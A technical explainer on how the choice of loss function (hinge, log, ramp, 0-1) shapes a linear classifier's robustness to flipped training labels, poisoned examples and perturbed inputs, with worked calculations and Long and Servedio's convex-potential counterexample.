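# How the loss function affects a linear classifier's robustness to flipped training labels and perturbed inputs

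## Losses, margins and the two kinds of tampering

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes using a weighted sum. Each input is a list of numbers x, such as the word counts of an email. The classifier has a list of weights w, one for each number, and an offset b. It predicts class +1 when the score w·x + b is positive and class −1 when it is negative. The inputs with a score of zero form a flat surface, called the decision boundary, that separates the two predicted classes. Linear classifiers are simple but still used. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, name malware detection and recommendation systems among their uses, and engineers also train them on features that a larger network has already extracted.

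A loss function gives each labelled example a loss based on its score and label. Training means picking a loss function and then searching for the w and b with the lowest average loss over the examples.

An attacker can corrupt the training examples, so that training produces a bad w and b, or alter the inputs that the trained classifier receives. Spam filters face both kinds of tampering. Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, points out that some of the people who press the "report spam" button are spammers, and their reports become wrong training labels. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, describe spammers who write "che4p" for "cheap" so that the filter misses the word. The loss function is used only in training, but it affects how large a change the spammer needs because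 it helps determine w and b.

### Score margin and geometric margin

The label y is +1 or −1. The score margin of an example is z = y(w·x + b). It is positive when the prediction is right, and every loss below is a function of z alone.

The scale of the score margin is arbitrary. With w = (3, 4) and b = 0, an example x = (1, 0.5) with label +1 has a score margin of 5. Doubling the weights to (6, 8) raises the score margin to 10 without moving the boundary or changing any prediction. The distance from the example to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w, and it equals 1 in both cases. The geometric margin is the smallest such distance over all correctly classified examples.

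This is why nearly every training method restrains ‖w‖. Suppose some w and b put every training example on its right side. Doubling them then lowers the log loss (defined below) of every example, doubling them again lowers it further, and the search has no endpoint. The support vector machine (SVM), the standard classifier built on the hinge loss, deals with this through a penalty. In the version that Biggio and colleagues give, training minimises

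½‖w‖² + C · (sum of the slacks),

where the slack of an example is the amount by which its score margin falls short of 1, and C sets the trade-off. Suya and colleagues write the same thing as an average hinge loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖²; with n training examples the two agree when C = 1/(λn).

Talwar uses a hard limit instead, ‖w‖ ≤ 1/γ, with all inputs inside a ball of radius 1. At that limit, a score margin of 1 corresponds to a distance of γ. The norm restraint therefore determines how score margin converts to distance, and a claim about what a loss does "at margin 1" can't be translated into distance without knowing the norm.

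### The four losses

The goal is a low error rate, which is the average of the 0-1 loss, defined as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The 0-1 loss is flat except for one jump, so a small change in w usually doesn't show which direction would reduce the error. Minimising it is also computationally hard in general. Classifiers are therefore usually trained by minimising a convex surrogate, a loss for which every local minimum is a global minimum. The hinge loss (used in SVMs) and the log loss (used in logistic regression) are convex surrogates. The ramp loss, which is the hinge loss capped at a maximum value, is not convex.

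- 0-1 loss: 1 if z ≤ 0, otherwise 0
- hinge loss: max(0, 1 − z)
- log loss: log(1 + exp(−z)), with the natural logarithm
- ramp loss: min(2, max(0, 1 − z))

| | z = 2 | z = 1 | z = 0 | z = −1 | z = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss, value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0-1 loss, slope | 0 | 0 | jump | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge loss, value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Hinge loss, slope | 0 | kink | −1 | −1 | −1 |
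| Log loss, value | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 10.0 |
| Log loss, slope | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.50 | −0.73 | −1.00 |
| Ramp loss, value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ramp loss, slope | 0 | kink | −1 | kink | 0 |

(At a kink the slope switches between 0 and −1.)

The last column matters most for mislabelled data. On badly wrong examples, the hinge loss and the log loss grow at the same rate. The log loss equals −z + log(1 + exp(z)), and for very negative z the second term approaches zero, leaving −z against the hinge loss's 1 − z. The gap between them therefore approaches 1, so the log loss is essentially no gentler than the hinge loss on gross outliers. The two losses differ mainly on examples that the classifier already gets right.

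The ramp loss came into SVM training as a way to make it faster. *Trading Convexity for Scalability* (Collobert, Sinz and colleagues, 2006) builds it as one hinge minus a second hinge shifted to the left. Each round of training replaces the subtracted part with a straight line and solves the resulting convex problem. Each round lowers the training objective, but the procedure is not guaranteed to reach the global minimum, so a theorem about the minimiser of the ramp loss may not describe the trained classifier. In an experiment with curved rather than linear boundaries, on a digit-recognition set with 10% label noise, the ramp loss made the SVM much sparser but no more accurate. The ramp-loss SVM kept 601 training examples in its solution and the ordinary SVM kept 3,317, while both had a test error of 0.5%.

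### Two meanings of "bounded hinge"

The ordinary hinge loss grows without bound as the margin decreases. It is 11 at margin −10 and 101 at margin −100. The phrase "bounded hinge loss" still appears in the literature, where it can mean either of two things.

It may mean the ramp loss, which Collobert, Sinz and colleagues, in the journal version of their work, describe as a "clipped" hinge loss. Or it may mean the plain hinge loss on a domain where neither w nor x can get large. Under Talwar's limits the score lies between −1/γ and 1/γ, so the hinge loss never exceeds 1 + 1/γ. For γ = 0.1 that is 11, exactly the value in the table for margin −10. A norm penalty has a similar effect by an indirect route. The all-zero classifier has an average hinge loss of 1, so the trained w must have (λ/2)‖w‖² ≤ 1, or it would do worse than zero; hence ‖w‖ ≤ √(2/λ). (The offset b needs a limit of its own.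 Talwar folds it into w as the weight on one extra constant input.)

Suya and colleagues use the phrase in a remark on how many samples their theorem requires. The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, which excludes the ramp loss, so they probably mean a hinge loss on a limited domain.

An attacker has very different opportunities under the two meanings. On a limited domain the slope is −1 all the way to the edge, so a corrupted example placed there has the highest loss. With the ramp loss, an example at margin −10 has no higher loss than one at margin −1. A guarantee for one meaning therefore does not necessarily hold for the other, even though they share a name.

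The ceiling of the ramp loss varies between papers. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) sets it at 2 and adds a parameter β for steepness; β = 1 gives the formula above. *Ramp Loss Linear Programming Support Vector Machine* sets it at 1, so the loss is already flat from margin 0 downwards. Only the version with ceiling 2 has values at z and −z that always add up to the same constant, a property that some theorems on label noise depend on.

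### Bounded value, bounded slope, zero slope beyond margin 1

Three properties of a loss do most of the work in the theorems on tampering, and it is easy to run them together.

A loss has *bounded value* if it never exceeds a fixed amount on any single example. The 0-1 loss and the ramp loss are bounded in this way, but the hinge loss and the log loss are not. No convex loss is bounded unless it is constant. A convex curve lies on or above each of its tangent lines, so if one of those lines slopes downwards to the right, it rises without limit to the left, and the curve must rise with it.

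*Bounded slope* means that shifting an example's margin changes its loss by at most a fixed multiple of the shift. The hinge, log and ramp losses have slopes between −1 and 0, so they meet this condition. The exponential loss exp(−z), used in the boosting method AdaBoost, and the square loss (1 − z)² have unbounded slopes, which are about −22,000 and −22 respectively at a margin of −10. The 0-1 loss does not have bounded slope either, because it jumps at zero.

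*Zero slope beyond margin 1* means that an example stops affecting the gradient once the classifier gets it right with a margin above 1. The 0-1, hinge and ramp losses have this property. The log loss does not, since its slope is −0.12 at margin 2 and still about −0.00005 at margin 10. These slopes are small, but their effects can add up when a training set has many such examples.

Talwar's robustness theorem requires the loss to have bounded slope, zero slope beyond margin 1, and a slope of −1 or steeper at every margin up to ½. The hinge loss meets these conditions as it stands. The log loss meets them only after it is flattened beyond margin 1, which Talwar mentions, and multiplied by about 2.65, because its slope at margin ½ is only −0.38. The ramp loss fails the steepness condition because it is flat below margin −1. Ghosh and colleagues require the losses at z and −z to sum to a constant,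 which forces the loss to have an upper bound. Talwar's steepness condition rules out an upper bound, so no loss can satisfy both sets of conditions and get both theorems' guarantees.

### Tampering with the training data

A description of a threat must cover what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Biggio and colleagues organise their analysis around these three points. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, also uses them in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, along with the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack happens.

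In the mildest case, random classification noise, there is no attacker, and each training label flips independently with the same probability η, below one half. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) traces this model to Angluin and Laird. Ghosh and colleagues call it uniform noise and also treat two looser versions, in which the flip rate depends on the class or on the input, as when annotators mislabel borderline images more often. A loss passes their strict test only if the classifier that minimizes it on noisy data is exactly as accurate, on clean data, as the classifier that minimizes it on clean data. They prove their results for the average loss over the whole distribution, which amounts to having unlimited examples, and offer only a plausibility argument for finite training sets.

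In adversarial label noise, an adversary chooses a fraction η of the labels to flip but leaves the inputs unchanged. The adversary can concentrate all the flips where they do the most damage, for example on one cluster near the boundary. The noise model determines what the adversary knows when choosing. In agnostic learning, as *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes it, the training examples are still independent draws from one distribution, so the adversary cannot tailor the flips to the particular sample. In nasty classification noise, the adversary sees the sample first. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) shows that seeing the sample gives the adversary no advantage against algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages.

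The right measure of success depends on where the odd labels come from. If they reflect a real pattern that no straight boundary fits, the learner should aim for low error on all the examples, including those with odd labels. If they come from spammers, it should aim for low error only on the honest examples. Talwar takes the second view, and so can hope for an error far below η. Both goals are hard to reach without further assumptions on the data. *Noise in Classification* (2020) calls the learning of linear classifiers "notoriously hard in the worst-case" when there is even a little adversarial noise. No choice of loss avoids this difficulty, so every positive theorem places conditions on the data, usually a margin.

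Under malicious noise, an adversary can change inputs as well as labels. Examples arrive one at a time, and whenever the adversary gets control of one, they can replace it with any input and label, knowing the earlier examples but not the later ones. A stronger variant, nasty sample noise, lets them choose which examples to replace; *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) treats nasty classification noise as the special case where they can change only labels. Controlling the inputs helps the adversary a lot. Under Talwar's conditions, hinge-loss training can tolerate a constant fraction of flipped labels, but his guarantee against arbitrary examples covers only a fraction proportional to the geometric margin.

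Most experiments study a variant of malicious noise in which the attacker adds points but removes none. Suya and colleagues let the attacker add up to ε times the number of clean examples, so ε = 3% allows 30 extra points for every 1,000. The points must lie in a feasible set, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker knows the clean data, the loss and the training algorithm, and tries to maximize the error on new clean test data. Suya and colleagues count an attack as effective only if it raises the error by more than the poisoning ratio, which for ε = 3% means more than 3 percentage points.

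Flipping a given number of labels is not equivalent to injecting the same number of points. Flipping a label amounts to deleting a correct example and inserting a copy with the wrong label, so each flip makes two changes to the training set. An injection makes only one, but the attacker can place the new point at the far edge of the feasible set. Which attack does more harm at a 3% budget depends on the data.

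### Tampering with the inputs

Input perturbation at test time does not belong on the same scale, because this attacker never touches the training set. They flip the prediction by making a change of bounded size to an input that the trained classifier would get right. The bound represents the requirement that the altered input still serve the attacker's purpose. A spam email, for example, must still sell the product. Biggio and colleagues distinguish an attacker with perfect knowledge, who knows w and b, from one with limited knowledge, who knows the features and the training algorithm and must build a substitute classifier to test attacks on. Perfect knowledge is often too pessimistic an assumption, but it gives a lower bound on the classifier's performance that does not depend on keeping the classifier secret.

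The measure of success is the robust error, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets wrong under at least one allowed perturbation. This includes inputs it gets wrong unperturbed, so the robust error is never below the ordinary error. It records only whether the attacker can cross the boundary, not how far. Biggio and colleagues' attacker pushes the score as far onto the wrong side as the limits allow, because a defender can stop an attack that barely crosses by moving the threshold a little.

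## One corrupted example, calculated exactly

With a smooth convex loss, training ends at the w and b where the loss gradients of all the examples and the gradient of any penalty sum to zero. Corrupting one example changes one term of that sum, by an amount that can be calculated from the loss formula.

### How a flip changes the gradient

Write ℓ′(z) for the slope of the loss at score margin z. An example's gradient with respect to w is ℓ′(z) times y·x, the input multiplied by its label. Flipping the label turns y into −y and z into −z, so the gradient becomes −ℓ′(−z) times y·x. The new gradient minus the old one is

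−(ℓ′(z) + ℓ′(−z)) y·x.

For the log loss, ℓ′(z) = −1/(1 + exp(z)), so the slopes at z and −z sum to −1 for every z. The hinge loss has slope −1 below margin 1 and slope 0 above it, so the sum is −2 when z is between −1 and 1, because both z and −z are then below 1, and −1 when z is outside that interval, because only one of them is. The ramp loss has slope −1 between −1 and 1 and slope 0 elsewhere, so the sum is −2 inside the interval and 0 outside it.

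| Change in the gradient | z between −1 and 1 | z outside [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | y·x | y·x |
| Hinge loss | 2y·x | y·x |
| Ramp loss | 2y·x | 0 |

Training moves w against the gradient, so each nonzero change pushes w towards −y·x, the direction that favours the wrong label.

Far from the boundary, the hinge and log losses respond almost identically to a flipped label. A correctly labeled example at margin 5 has a log-loss slope of −0.007, so it hardly affects training. After the flip, the slope is −0.993, and the example pushes the classifier in the opposite direction with nearly the maximum strength. Under the ramp loss, the example has no effect before or after the flip.

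Near the boundary, a flipped label changes the gradient of the ramp loss as much as that of the hinge loss, so an adversary facing the ramp loss should flip labels there. The table's 2 for these losses and 1 for the log loss do not rank them, because doubling the log loss would double its entry but, without a penalty, leave the trained classifier unchanged. The size of the region "near the boundary" also changes during training. At w = 0 and b = 0 every example has margin zero, so every flip changes the ramp gradient by 2y·x, however far out the input lies.

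Flipping a label does not always change the gradient much, even when the loss has unbounded slope. For the square loss, a flip changes the gradient by 4y·x at every margin, because the unbounded parts of the slopes before and after the flip cancel. For the exponential loss they add up, and a flip at margin 10 changes the gradient by about 22,000 y·x.

### From the gradient to the weights

How far w moves also depends on the curvature of the training objective. Robust statistics, the study of how estimates respond to bad data, has a standard tool for this, the influence function. Christmann and Van Messem (2008), in *Bouligand Derivatives and Robustness of Support Vector Machines for Regression*, define it as a limit. Replace a small share ε of the data with copies of one chosen example, retrain, and divide the change in the classifier by ε. The influence of the example is the value that this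 ratio approaches as ε goes to zero. For a smooth loss it is

−H⁻¹ ℓ′(z) y·x,

plus a term that is the same for every chosen example. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective, so the formula is the inverse curvature times the example's gradient, with a minus sign.

To estimate the effect of flipping a label, replace the example's gradient in the formula with the change in that gradient caused by the flip. With the log loss averaged over n examples, one flip moves w by roughly −H⁻¹ y·x / n. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) chooses which labels to flip using a formula of this kind, which has a closed form for logistic regression.

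Under the log loss, an example contributes the most curvature at the boundary, where the second derivative is 0.25. At margin 5 it is 0.007. When a classifier has wide score margins on nearly all its examples, the objective therefore has little curvature around w, and a gradient of a given size moves w a long way. A penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² limits this movement by adding λ to the curvature in every direction.

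The hinge loss is harder to treat this way because its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. Christmann and Van Messem handle kinked losses with a one-sided derivative and prove bounded influence for several of them in regression. Their proofs assume that the outputs do not concentrate at or near a kink. But a trained SVM often has examples exactly at the hinge's kink, the ones Biggio and colleagues describe as lying exactly on the margin.

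For the SVM, one example's contribution to the weights can be bounded exactly without derivatives. Biggio and colleagues write the solution as w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, where each αᵢ lies between 0 and C, so one example adds a vector of length at most C‖xᵢ‖ to w. Setting the gradient to zero gives the same form for the log loss with a norm penalty, with αᵢ = C/(1 + exp(zᵢ)). In both cases, C caps the coefficient αᵢ but not the length of xᵢ.

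### Why a bounded slope is not enough

The literature seems to disagree about whether these methods are robust. Fitting logistic regression by maximum likelihood minimises the log loss without a penalty. In *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, Pregibon (1981) calls this fit "extremely sensitive" to outlying labels and extreme inputs, and in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, Victoria-Feser (2002) finds that both kinds of error can distort it. But in *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, Christmann and Steinwart (2004) argue that many convex methods are robust, with SVMs and a version of logistic regression as special cases.

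The conflict mostly disappears once the conditions are stated. Christmann and Steinwart study kernel methods, which replace the dot product between two inputs with a more general similarity function, the kernel. As Christmann and Van Messem restate the result, the influence function is bounded if the kernel and the loss's first and second derivatives are all bounded. The popular Gaussian kernel is bounded because it gives every input a similarity of 1 with itself. A linear classifier uses the dot product, which gives an input a similarity of ‖x‖² with itself, so the theorem covers linear classifiers only where the inputs have limited length, as with pixel values or normalised vectors. Pregibon's setting has no limit on input length and no penalty.

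The gradient shows where the trouble comes from. Basu, Ghosh and colleagues (2016), in *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models*, write the condition for the log-loss minimum, with labels 0 and 1, as

Σ (π(xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ = 0,

where π(x) is the predicted probability of label 1. The bracket always lies between −1 and 1, but x can be as long as the data allow. Suppose an input moves outwards along a fixed direction that is not parallel to the boundary. If its label is right, the bracket shrinks exponentially, much faster than x grows, and the example becomes harmless. If its label is wrong, the bracket approaches 1 in size and the gradient grows in proportion to ‖x‖. In a one-input calculation, *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities* (2016) finds this pattern for ordinary logistic regression: unbounded influence,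 with larger values where label and input do not match.

*Robust Logistic Regression and Classification* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a plot of examples on a line. Without corruption, the fitted probability curve separates the classes well. After one negative example is moved over towards the positive ones, the new curve lies far from the correct one and gives wrong predictions on clean examples. This corrupts the input, but flipping a label can produce the same kind of example, an input among one class with the label of the other.

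If a loss's slope shrinks on badly wrong examples, the gradient stays bounded only if the slope falls at least as fast as 1/|z|, because |z| grows in proportion to ‖x‖ along a fixed direction. As Feng and colleagues describe it, an estimator that Pregibon proposed in 1982 keeps the log loss up to a threshold c and replaces any larger loss t with 2√(ct) − c. The slope then falls only as 1/√|z|, so the gradient still grows as √‖x‖. Feng and colleagues report, citing earlier work, that this estimator is not robust to extreme inputs.

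Basu and colleagues study an estimator that multiplies each term of the sum above by a weight that falls exponentially. With its tuning parameter at ½, an example at margin −10 has a weight of about 0.007. The corresponding loss is bounded, so it is not convex. *Robust mislabel logistic regression* uses a similar correction and reports that at strong settings, as a side effect, the fit depends mainly on the points near the boundary. These are also the points where a flip changes the ramp gradient by 2y·x.

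Even with the ramp loss, the gradient is unbounded if inputs can have any length. A very long input almost parallel to the boundary has a margin near zero and a gradient of length ‖x‖. But moving w by 2/‖x‖ in the direction of x is enough to carry the margin across the whole band from −1 to 1, beyond which the slope is zero. The influence function reflects only the initial gradient, so it can greatly overstate the damage here.

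### Ten examples on a line

Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the classifier has one weight w and no offset, so only the sign of w affects its predictions. Nine clean examples have y·x = 1, and any positive w classifies them correctly. The tenth has a flipped label and y·x = −k, where k > 0 is the input's distance from zero.

The total hinge loss is 9 max(0, 1 − w) + max(0, 1 + kw). Its slope between w = −1/k and w = 1 is k − 9. If k is below 9, the slope is negative and the minimum is at w = 1. If k is above 9, the slope is positive and the minimum is at w = −1/k, where the classifier misclassifies all nine clean examples and matches only the flipped label.

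The log loss also has its minimum at a negative w exactly when k exceeds 9, because its total slope at w = 0 is (k − 9)/2.

| Trained weight | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 12 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | 1 | 1 | −0.083 | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Log loss | 2.20 | 0.027 | −0.040 | −0.030 | −0.005 |
| Ramp loss, global minimum | 1 or more | 1 or more | 1 or more | 1 or more | 1 or more |

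No convex loss with a negative slope at margin zero does better. The slope of the total loss at w = 0 is ℓ′(0)(9 − k), which is positive when k > 9, and a convex function with a positive slope at zero has its minimum to the left of zero. A norm penalty doesn't help, because its slope at w = 0 is zero.

The last columns show weights shrinking towards zero as the outlier gets worse. *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* (Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck, 2002) proves more generally that severe outliers drive the logistic regression estimate to zero, never to infinity. This can be a total failure for a classifier, although it may seem mild to a statistician estimating the size of an effect. A weight of −0.005 misclassifies the same clean examples as a weight of −5.

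With many features, the same argument shows only that the trained w must have a positive dot product with Σ yᵢxᵢ, which rules out half of all directions. But if the data are symmetric around the true direction, we can still use the sum to predict when the classifier reverses.

A simulation by Feng and colleagues allows a rough check. They generated 1,000 clean examples with 20 features, then added outliers with much longer input vectors and labels opposite to those given by the true rule. Calculated from their settings, y·x along the true direction averages about 0.7 for a clean example and about −4.6 for an outlier, so the clean and outlier totals cancel at roughly 0.15 outliers per clean example. Ordinary logistic regression began to break down at a ratio of 0.2, and its test error reached 80%, worse than guessing.

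Feng and colleagues' method discards very long inputs and then maximises a trimmed sum of score margins. Its test error stayed around 40% even as the outliers became nearly as numerous as the clean examples. On clean data, however, it estimated the weights less accurately than ordinary logistic regression, with an error of 0.13 against 0.06 in the version of the task with random logistic labels.

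### The wrong minimum of the ramp loss

The ramp loss resists the outlier because the flipped example's loss is at most 2. At w = 1, the nine clean examples have zero loss and the total is 2 for any k ≥ 1. For negative w, the total never drops below 9. The global minimum is therefore at a positive w, which is the correct sign, however far out the flipped example lies.

Finding that minimum is another matter. For k = 12 the total ramp loss is:

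| Range of w | Total ramp loss |
|---|---|
| w ≤ −1 | 18 |
| −1 to −1/12 | 9 − 9w |
| −1/12 to 1/12 | 10 + 3w |
| 1/12 to 1 | 11 − 9w |
| w ≥ 1 | 2 |

At w = 0, the loss is 10 and its slope is +3, so gradient descent with small steps moves left from there and stops at w = −1/12, where the loss is 9.75. The global minimum, with a loss of 2, is to the right, past a local maximum at w = 1/12. The loss at that maximum is only 0.25 higher than at w = 0, but gradient descent doesn't cross it because small steps never increase the loss. Starting just to the right of the maximum would lead to the correct side, while starting below −1 would leave w unchanged, because the slope there is zero.

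The bad local minimum is exactly the hinge solution for k = 12. No example has a margin below −1 there, so the cap on the loss has no effect. The procedure of Collobert and colleagues, which replaces the subtracted hinge with a straight line in each round, also does not move if it starts from the hinge solution, because the subtracted hinge is flat there and the next round solves the ordinary hinge problem again. In this example, the minimiser of the ramp loss withstands any k, but ramp-loss training that starts from zero fails at k = 9, the same threshold as the hinge loss.

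The 0-1 loss also has a good minimum that is hard to find. In *Stochastic coordinate descent for 01 loss and its sensitivity to adversarial attacks*, Xie, Xue and Roshan plot two columns of three points each, plus one outlier. When the outlier has the same label as the column on its side, the hinge loss, the log loss, their regularised versions and the 0-1 loss all give a nearly vertical boundary between the columns. Switching the outlier's label skews the boundary for all the convex objectives but does not move the 0-1 boundary.

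Minimising the 0-1 loss exactly is too hard in general, so Xie and colleagues search for an approximate minimum using very large steps and 100 random restarts. Their average test error across 52 public datasets was 13.5%, against 13.2% for a tuned linear SVM, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No labels in these datasets were deliberately flipped, so the comparison shows that the search is workable but gives little evidence of how robust it is to poisoning.

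### From one example to a dataset

Some exact results carry over to many flips. Under the log loss, ℓ(−z) − ℓ(z) = z, so flipping an example's label adds exactly y(w·x + b) to the total loss. A set of flips therefore adds a linear function of w and b to the clean objective. If two sets of flips have the same number of labels from each class and the same sum of y·x, they produce the same classifier, even if the individual examples differ.

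A norm penalty also limits how far the tilt can move w. With no offset, a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² and inputs of norm at most R, flipping m of n labels moves the log-loss solution by at most mR/(λn). The limit for the hinge loss is twice that, because a flip inside the band changes the gradient by twice as much. The ramp loss has no comparable limit, since a single flip can change which of two distant minima is lower.

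These limits can be loose, and the influence function can be badly wrong for changes of realistic size. Take the ten examples again with k = 12, this time with the summed log loss and a penalty of ½w². Before the flip, when the tenth example has y·x = +12, training gives w = 1.56. The influence formula predicts that the flip will move w by −5.24, to −3.68. Retraining gives w = −0.039, a move of −1.60, while the exact limit on the move is 12. The predicted weight has the right sign but is more than 90 times too large in magnitude. The formula uses the curvature at w = 1.56, which is 2.3, with almost none of it from the tenth example. Near w = 0 that example alone contributes about 34, so w stops moving much sooner than the formula predicts.

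Choosing the worst set of flips is harder still. An adversary who can flip 10 labels out of 1,000 has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets to choose from. The harm from one flip also depends on the others, because each flip changes the trained weights and the curvature of the loss at those weights. In one of its attacks, *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* recomputes the influences after every flip. A successful attack shows that a certain number of flips is enough to change a prediction, but fewer might also be enough.

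## Constructed cases in which convex losses fail under flipped labels

In the ten-example calculation, the flipped example reversed the classifier only because it was more than nine times as far from the origin as the clean ones. Convex losses can also fail without such distant inputs. In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2010) construct small datasets, with every input inside a disc of radius 1, on which random label flips at any rate reduce classifiers trained with a large family of convex losses to 50% accuracy.

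### The theorem and its conditions

Boosting methods build a classifier as a weighted vote over simple rules. If the simple rules are the features themselves, the vote is a linear classifier without an offset. AdaBoost and its relatives choose the weights by reducing a loss one weight at a time. Long and Servedio's theorem applies to any loss that meets four conditions, which they call a convex potential:

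- It is convex and never increases as the margin grows.
- It has a slope at every margin, and the slope changes continuously.
- Its slope at margin zero is negative.
- It approaches zero as the margin goes to infinity.

For every convex potential and every flip rate η strictly between 0 and ½, there are four examples in the plane that a line through the origin separates with a positive margin, but the weights that minimise the expected loss under random flips misclassify two of them. Because the expected loss averages over all possible flips, the failure is not due to an unlucky sample, and more data of the same kind would not fix it.

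The log loss meets all four conditions even though its slope is never steeper than −1, so a bounded slope does not prevent failure here. The hinge loss does not meet them, because it has a kink at margin 1. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, treat the linear SVM as covered by the theorem, but Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, list the hinge loss among those outside their definition. A direct calculation shows that the hinge loss still fails on the same four examples.

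### The four examples

All four labels are +1, and g is a small positive number below 1/6:

- (1, 0), the "large margin" example
- (g, 5g), the "puller"
- (g, −g), the "penalizer", which appears twice

The weights (1, 0) classify all four correctly, with a geometric margin of g. Long and Servedio prove only that a suitable g exists for each loss and flip rate. The numbers that follow come from a separate calculation with g = 0.04, no offset and no penalty.

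If a label flips with probability η, an example with clean margin z has expected loss (1 − η)ℓ(z) + ηℓ(−z). The slope of this expression, the noisy slope, is

(1 − η)ℓ′(z) − ηℓ′(−z).

At a 10% flip rate it takes these values:

| Noisy slope | z = −1 | z = 0 | z just below 1 | z just above 1 | very large z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | kink | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Log loss | −0.63 | −0.40 | −0.17 | −0.17 | +0.1 |
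| Ramp loss | kink | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

With the hinge loss, an example's expected loss rises once its margin exceeds 1, because the loss on its correctly labeled copies stays at zero while the loss on its flipped copies keeps growing. With the log loss, the expected loss starts to rise at a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. With the ramp loss, it never rises as the margin grows.

With weights (w₁, w₂), the margins are w₁ for the large-margin example, g(w₁ + 5w₂) for the puller and g(w₁ − w₂) for each penalizer. The weights (25, 0) give the puller and the penalizers a margin of 1, but they give the large-margin example a margin of 25, so a flipped copy of it has a hinge loss of 26. The hinge minimiser is instead (1, 4.8), which gives the large-margin example and the puller a margin of 1 but misclassifies the penalizers, each with a margin of −0.152.

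To see why the better classifier loses, move in a straight line from (1, 4.8) to (25, 0). The puller's margin stays at 1 throughout. The penalizers' margin rises to 1, which lowers their combined expected loss by 1.84. But the large-margin example's expected hinge loss rises by 2.4, so the total goes from 2.64 to 3.2. Under the ramp loss, the saving on the penalizers is the same and the large-margin example costs nothing extra, because a flipped copy's loss stops at 2. The total falls all the way, from 2.64 to 0.8. (So training that starts from the hinge solution can go downhill to a correct classifier here, which it could not do with the ten examples on a line.)

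The log-loss minimiser is about (2.75, 4.5), which gives margins of 2.75, 1.01 and −0.07. It, too, misclassifies both penalizers.

These failures occur only above a threshold flip rate. The hinge loss fails when η/(1 − 2η) exceeds 2.4g, which for g = 0.04 means a flip rate above 8.05%. At that rate, the minimiser jumps from (25, 0) to (1, 4.8). The log loss fails above about 4.97%, while the ramp loss at its global minimum never fails below 50%. A smaller g lowers the hinge loss's threshold, so the construction can make the hinge loss fail at any nonzero flip rate. At 1% flips, a g below about 0.0042 is enough.

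Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that the example depends on the classifier having no offset. Every label is +1, so a positive offset b with zero weights would classify everything correctly. Adding −x with label −1 for each original example x fixes this. At b = 0 each new example has the same margin as its original, so the best weights do not change. Moving b away from zero raises one margin in each pair and lowers the other by the same amount, which cannot reduce the total loss when the expected loss is convex. The hinge loss and the log loss therefore fail on the resulting eight examples even with an offset.

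### Why it works for every convex potential

Long and Servedio's proof sets the derivatives of the expected loss to zero. The derivative with respect to w₂ is zero when five times the puller's noisy slope equals twice a penalizer's. The derivative with respect to w₁ is zero when the large-margin example's noisy slope and g times the total noisy slope of the puller and the two penalizers sum to zero.

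The proof uses a solution with w₂ = (1 + g)w₁, just far enough from the correct direction to put the penalizers on the wrong side. The product g·w₁ is chosen first, so that the w₂ equation holds. Such a value exists because both sides of the equation start negative, with the puller's side lower, and as the product grows, the puller's side rises past zero while the penalizers' side never rises.

Only g remains to be chosen. When g is tiny, w₁ is huge, and the large-margin example's noisy slope is positive and outweighs the nearly negligible contributions of the other three. When g is large, that slope is negative, and all the contributions have the same sign. At some value of g in between, the contributions cancel exactly, and because the objective is convex, the point where they cancel is a global minimum.

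Convexity makes the noisy slope positive at large margins. The correct copies of the example have almost no slope there, while its flipped copies have a slope at least as steep as at margin zero. This is true however slowly the loss grows at negative margins. For example, clipping the slope of the log loss so that it is never steeper than −0.5 makes the loss a straight line at negative margins and leaves it unchanged at positive ones. The clipped loss is still a convex potential, so the theorem still applies. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, likewise prove that ordinary gradient clipping does not in general give robustness to flipped labels.

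Stopping the training early does not help either. Rotating the four examples about the origin rotates the minimiser with them, and Long and Servedio choose a rotation that puts the minimiser on one of the axes. They show that boosting then reaches it in the first round, so stopping after any round gives the bad classifier.

They also consider a fixed limit on |w₁| + |w₂|, using a different dataset of two examples, both labelled +1: (2g, −g) with weight 1 + ε and (−g, 2g) with weight 1. If g is small enough, every margin within the limit is close to zero, where the loss is nearly a straight line. Training then sets w₁ to the limit and w₂ to zero, because the loss has a steeper slope in w₁, and the resulting classifier gets the second example wrong. The same happens on clean labels, where the slopes for w₁ and w₂ are in the ratio 1 + 2ε to 1 − ε. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite the result as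 showing that this kind of limit does not give robustness to flips. But their own definition of robustness compares training on noisy labels with training on clean ones, so by that definition this dataset is an example of a limit that is too tight for the data, not a counterexample to robustness.

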